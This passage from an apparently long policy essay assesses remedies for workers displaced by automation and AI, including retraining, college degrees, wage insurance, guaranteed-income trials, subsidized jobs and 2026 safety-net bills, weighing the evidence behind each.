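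Jacobs and Canedy were more pessimistic after analyzing 23 million records from WIOA programs. They scored each participant from −1 to 1, weighting changes in pay and moves to less routine work equally. The median was 0.01, or almost no change. About 45 percent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. The score leaves out people who stayed unemployed, so the actual results are probably worse.

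The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5 percent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training, so their result applies mostly to people who got job-search help. Their study has no control group, and it measures exposure to older kinds of automation, not to AI. Its most useful finding is that apprenticeships had the highest success rate. But apprenticeships made up just 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24, and here too employers chose whom to take.

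Trump's review of federal retraining programs could change that mix. The review focuses on the needs of emerging industries, which is consistent with evidence that employers should have a part in training, but less consistent with evidence that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained less. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) emphasizes speed and commitment more, and recommends that compensation and adjustment "go hand in hand."

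### Whether a degree protects against AI

Miller based her case for college on unemployment rates among Americans aged 25 to 34, which she gave as 2 percent for those with college degrees and 8 percent for those who stopped their education after high school. This correlation doesn't show how much the degree itself helps, because people who finish college tend to have had better schools and richer parents, and those advantages would help them find work without a degree. If employers use degrees partly to rank applicants, a degree will also be worth less when more people have one.

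The evidence that college raises pay is firmer. Hyman cites older studies that found lasting gains from community-college and four-year degrees, whereas the gains from short vocational courses faded. But these studies describe past labor markets, and Miller was making a claim about the future when she wrote in May 2017 that college was "more valuable than ever" because the jobs still relatively safe from automation required higher education. Her claim matched the forecasts of the time, which put the lowest-paid jobs at the greatest risk.

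Six years later, Miller's article *In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk* (August 24, 2023) reported that the pattern had changed because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were most relevant to office jobs that need cognitive skills, creativity and a high level of education. Brynjolfsson, who had recommended loans for coding boot camps in 2017, told Miller he had expected creative and technical skills to protect people. "Now that's all been upended," he said. Miller's own list of things to teach children had included coding and creativity. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2023), which David Autor co-directs, highlighted the article's point that AI might create opportunities for workers with less formal education.

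Later data support the reversal, but only for exposure. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) combined what the AI company's technology could do with how people actually used it, and found that workers in the most exposed professions were more likely to be highly educated and well paid. Exposure does not necessarily mean job loss. A lawyer who drafts contracts faster with AI counts as exposed whether the firm then takes on more clients or employs fewer lawyers.

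The most worrying figures are for people starting their careers. Work Shift, a publication on education and employment, reported in 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among workers of similar age elsewhere. A hiring slump with some other cause could produce much the same gap if it hit the same occupations. In a paper that Work Shift covered, Lipson compared three explanations for the slowdown in entry-level hiring and judged the data inconclusive, as most experts do.

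Some economists think the attention to graduates is misplaced. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that back-office jobs deserve more attention because they are "anchor jobs for families and households." In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) examined both how exposed workers were and how well they could cope with losing a job. They found that 3.3 million people, 2.5 percent of the workers they studied, were highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, most of them in clerical and administrative support jobs. Other highly exposed workers had relatively strong means to adjust. A degree may therefore still help people recover from losing a job to AI, even if it no longer keeps them out of exposed occupations.

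## Income support, wage insurance and public jobs

Displaced workers still have bills to pay while they retrain, even if the course is good, and many who find new work earn less than before. Most of the other remedies in *How to Beat the Robots* try to raise incomes or create jobs. Miller often commented on whether politicians would accept a remedy but seldom on whether it worked.

### Wage insurance

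Unemployment benefits normally stop when someone takes a full-time job, however badly it pays. Wage insurance starts at that point. Miller illustrated it with machinists, a shrinking occupation with a median wage of $19.50 an hour, and home health aides, a growing one with a median of $10.50. She wrote that the Obama administration had proposed wage insurance "to make up the difference". The plan would have made up half of it:

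hourly income = new wage + ½ × (old wage − new wage) = $10.50 + ½ × $9.00 = $15.00

The January 2016 plan, set out in the White House's *Improving Economic Security by Strengthening and Modernizing the Unemployment Insurance System* (2016), would have capped payments at $10,000 over two years and covered only workers who had spent at least three years in the old job and earned less than $50,000 in the new one. At an extra $4.50 an hour, a machinist who became a full-time aide would collect $9,360 in the first year and reach the cap in the fourth week of the second. The worker would lose $37,440 in wages over the two years, and the insurance would replace 27 percent of that.

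The 46 percent pay cut in this example is extreme. According to the White House, experienced workers who start over earn at least 10 percent less on average, and those with more than 20 years in their old job earn nearly a quarter less. For a machinist who lost a quarter of his wage, half the loss over two years comes to about $10,100, so the cap would hardly matter to him, though it matters a great deal to workers with the largest pay cuts.

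Wage insurance is also meant to get people back to work sooner. The payment is largest for the worst-paid jobs, so it makes low offers more acceptable and gives people more reason to search. But they may settle for a worse job than they could have found and be stuck with it when the payments end. When Miller wrote, nobody had good American evidence on which effect was stronger. A Canadian trial that offered 75 percent of the lost wage had modest results, but few people collected the money, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks.

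*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) provided the evidence seven years later. Trade Adjustment Assistance had included permanent wage insurance since 2009, on almost the same terms as Obama's plan, but workers had to be at least 50 when they found their new job. The paper therefore used Census records on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who were slightly too young.

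Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues measured the same age gap among workers whose petitions for trade assistance the Labor Department had rejected, then subtracted it.

| Change at age 50, two years after job loss | Share employed | Earnings as a share of former earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with approved petitions | +8.8 points | +7.0 points |
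| Workers with rejected petitions | −7.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Difference, the estimated effect of wage insurance | about 16.5 points | about 14 points |

Roughly half the estimate comes from the rejected group, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether those workers are a fair comparison. A check at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance stays the same, suggests they are. Employment among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among rejected workers at 50.

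Over the first two years, eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned $18,260 (27 percent) more in total, not counting the insurance payments. With different samples, this estimate ranges from about $12,000 to $22,000. Most of the gain came from less time out of work, and Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people had settled for lower wages. They also calculate that the program paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

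These results are better than anything Miller could have cited for the other remedies, but they don't fully support her example of machinists moving into health care, because eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industries. Workers under 50 had to attend training to keep their extended unemployment benefits, so some of the early gap in employment may reflect the time they spent in class. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, suggested that wage insurance and training might have similar effects in the long run.

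Obama's plan would have covered displaced workers of all ages, and there is less evidence about a program that broad. A 30-year-old has more years to benefit from training than an older worker, and more to lose from choosing a job hastily. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the program in the study, and employers did not know who they were. If most displaced workers had wage insurance, some employers might offer lower wages, and people who found jobs faster might take them from others. The claim that the program pays for itself is least certain at that scale.

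### Universal basic income

Miller called a universal basic income "much more fanciful, at least in the United States," though she noted it was gaining support among thinkers of different political views. Robert Reich, labor secretary under President Clinton, told her that the country should first expand the earned-income tax credit and "ultimately" guarantee everyone at least subsistence. Critics feared that people would work less, while supporters hoped they would go back to school or do work they cared about, but Miller cited no evidence for either prediction.

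Her articles on the December 2016 report do not mention its case against the idea. In the speech the Executive Office of the President reprinted, Furman criticized proposals to replace some or all of the safety net, including food assistance and Medicaid, with a cash grant to everyone. He thought automation would leave many people without the skills or connections to get the good jobs it created, but he did not expect it to make most people unemployable. He objected to a policy "premised on giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed."

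Furman's objection is strong against a grant that replaces Medicaid, since a flat payment gives a sick person no more than a healthy one. It is weaker against Reich's version, which would begin by rewarding work and, as Miller quoted it, did not abolish anything. Furman's objection also depends on there being enough jobs for people to move into.

Trials have since tested some of the predictions. Miller's article quoted Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI, on the need for "some sort of redistribution". He later helped fund one of the largest trials. That trial, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

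In the January 2026 revision of the paper, the larger payments lowered the share of recipients in the labor market by 4.1 percentage points and cut recipients' work by one to two hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' annual income was about $1,800 lower than the comparison group's. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents, so its total income still rose by 72 cents.

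The critics were right that recipients would work less, although the fall of 5 to 6 percent in hours and income was moderate. The results matched the supporters' hopes less well. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure and did not get better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in degrees or new businesses, only tentative signs of more education among people in their twenties. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. The researchers add that leisure also has value, since people chose it over more income.

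Results from other trials conflict. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American pilots that started between 2017 and 2025. The 30 randomized trials with employment results show an average employment gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the four largest show an average loss of 3.2 points. Half the trials paid 151 people or fewer, too few to measure a change of this size reliably, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out of the data. The larger trials deserve more weight, especially the one in Illinois and Texas, which tracked nearly all its participants.

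Advocates interpret the evidence differently. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, citing a substantial rise in full-time work in nearly 60 percent of programs. But the report combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many pilots also began while the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when more people would have found full-time work anyway.

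A temporary payment to a few thousand people cannot show what a permanent payment to everyone would do. People who know the money will stop after three years have a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent income might reduce work more. It might also persuade more people to start a long course of study. If everyone received it, attitudes to work could change, and employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost around $3 trillion a year, and the taxes needed to fund it would also affect work.

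Alaska comes closer, because its oil fund has long paid a yearly dividend to all residents. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found no effect on employment and another that found a modest reduction. But the dividend was $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on, and it came from oil revenue instead of a new tax.

### Subsidized employment and other new jobs

In subsidized employment, the government pays all or part of a worker's wage at a public agency, charity or company. Jared Bernstein, Vice President Biden's former chief economist, told Miller that the approach "has a better track record than people think." To support his claim, Miller cited a Georgetown University study covering 40 years, the only review of program evaluations in her article. She wrote that it had found the programs successful at things like improving skills and reducing dependence on public benefits.

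The review, *Lessons Learned from 40 Years of Subsidized Employment Programs* (Dutta-Gupta, Grant and colleagues, 2016), is favorable but more qualified than that. Only 15 of the models had been rigorously evaluated. Some raised employment and earnings, a few for years, and some reduced families' use of public benefits or kept people out of prison. All seven models with published cost-benefit analyses showed a net benefit to society at some sites and for some groups, but only four were definitely or probably worth their cost overall. The researchers warned that successful programs are more likely to get such an analysis.

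The bigger problem is that most participants, unlike Miller's machinist, had serious barriers to work, such as a criminal record, a disability or homelessness. Dutta-Gupta and colleagues listed older workers pushed out by economic change among the possible beneficiaries, but found that few programs targeted or even reached older adults. They also described temporary jobs for the long-term unemployed during recessions, which would suit displaced workers better, but they focused on programs for disadvantaged people.

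Later trials make it harder to assume that the benefits would carry over. Cummings and Bloom (2020), in *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?*, summarized randomized evaluations of 13 programs. Almost all the programs raised employment and earnings in the first year, when many participants were in the subsidized jobs. About half still had an effect in the second year, and four raised earnings for longer. The gains went mostly to the people who were hardest to employ. A machinist with 20 years of steady work has already shown that he can hold a job, so he needs an employer who wants a machinist or a new occupation that pays as well.

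A subsidized job would still give him an income in a town with no vacancies, which is closer to what Bernstein had in mind. Miller mentioned gardening in parks and reading to older people as possible "make-work". She also discussed Trump's plan to put people to work on roads and bridges, partly through tax credits for companies, but pointed out that construction was also being automated and that not everyone had the skills. Bernstein suggested attracting advanced manufacturers, such as makers of battery storage, and helping people pay to move, though Miller noted that many would rather stay.

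Lawrence Katz proposed paying care workers more. "Nothing says home health aide has to be a minimum wage job," he told Miller. She thought a raise was unlikely without stronger unions. Higher pay would reduce the machinist's loss for as long as he stayed in the job, whereas wage insurance would cover part of it for two years at most. But Medicaid pays for much of this care, so taxpayers would fund much of the raise.

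### Political support and practical effect

Miller's judgments about the smaller remedies are easier to compare in a table, because she did not expect all the popular ones to help.

| Remedy | Political prospects, according to Miller | Effect, according to Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Larger earned-income tax credit | Apparent support in both parties | Rewards low-income people for working |
| Looser licensing | Support in both parties | "Would surely help" |
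| Easier rules for hiring contractors | More feasible than portable benefits | Not necessarily good for workers |
| Benefits that workers keep between jobs | Unlikely, given the fight over health care | Would make people less dependent on an employer |
| Job sharing | "Science fiction," in Tyler Cowen's words | Successful in Germany |
| Higher minimum wage | Liberals in favor, many conservatives against | Could make robots cheaper than people |
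| Tax on companies that own robots | No agreement | No evidence given |

Licensing reform is the only remedy that Miller described as both popular and sure to work, but she was too confident. The Executive Office of the President reported that licensing can reduce employment in the licensed occupations. It also reported that workers without a license earn roughly 7 percent less than similar workers with one. Abolishing a license could therefore let a displaced worker into an occupation but also lower the pay there.

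The earned-income tax credit has better evidence, though mostly for parents. Vivalt and colleagues cite research that it drew single mothers into work, while some married mothers may have worked less. In trials for adults without dependent children, a larger credit raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in New York and by a statistically insignificant 1 point in Atlanta. Earnings did not rise significantly in either city. The credit depends on a worker's current income and family, not on how much pay he has lost. In 2017 a single person without children could not receive it above about $15,000 of income, so Miller's full-time home health aide, on nearly $22,000, would have received nothing.

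By 2016, according to the White House, 28 states already had job-sharing programs, so the idea was less fanciful than Cowen suggested. Employers in these programs cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some people, and the workers received partial unemployment benefits. Job sharing works well when demand will recover, but it only delays the loss of jobs if a machine has permanently taken over the work.

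The minimum wage would help people who remain in low-paid work, including former machinists, as long as employers keep them on. To reduce the risk of job losses, the think tank Third Way proposed varying the minimum wage with the local cost of living, from $9.35 in Killeen, Texas, to $12.60 in San Francisco. A robot tax, which Bill Gates had suggested, could raise money for other remedies, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a robot. A tax on industrial machines would not cover the software that now threatens office work.

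### The safety net in 2026

Miller's March article did not discuss unemployment insurance, the program most displaced workers would turn to first. In 2016 fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received it. Nine states had cut the maximum duration below the usual 26 weeks, and 38 percent of recipients used up their state benefits. According to the White House, Obama's plan would have required every state to offer at least 26 weeks, covered more part-time workers, and automatically provided up to 52 more weeks in states with high unemployment or rapid job losses.

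Ten years later, Democrats were still asking for the 26 weeks. On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by January 2028. It would also set a minimum share of wages that benefits must replace, and create a jobseeker allowance and "transition wages" for people who retrain. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The national rate has been that high in only two periods since the mid-1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020. AI could eliminate many clerical jobs without raising the national rate to that level.

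Wage insurance ended when Trade Adjustment Assistance did, in 2022, two years before Hyman and colleagues published evidence that wage insurance worked. Robert Litan, who has proposed wage insurance since the 1980s, returned to the subject in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026).

Other parts of the safety net have become harder to use. The tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025 extended the work rules in food assistance to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose children are all 14 or older. People covered by these rules generally lose their benefits after three months unless they work, train or volunteer for about 80 hours a month. From January 2027, states must generally apply a similar 80-hour requirement to adults covered by the Medicaid expansion under Obama's health care law. These changes will affect displaced workers most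 if their unemployment benefits have run out or they never qualified for any.

In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed that the technology industry pay for some of this help. Supporters quoted in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describe a tax on big technology companies that would finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. The tax resembles Gates's robot tax, but it would fall on the companies that profit from AI rather than on every business that uses a machine.

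Any program reserved for people displaced by AI would have to establish why applicants lost their jobs. This was hard under Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose investigators had to separate the effects of imports from those of automation and approved only about 61 percent of petitions. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the problem by calling for more support for people who lose a job "for any reason". Wyden's changes to unemployment insurance would work in much the same way.

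Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Wyden's had only Democratic co-sponsors when he introduced it, and both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.
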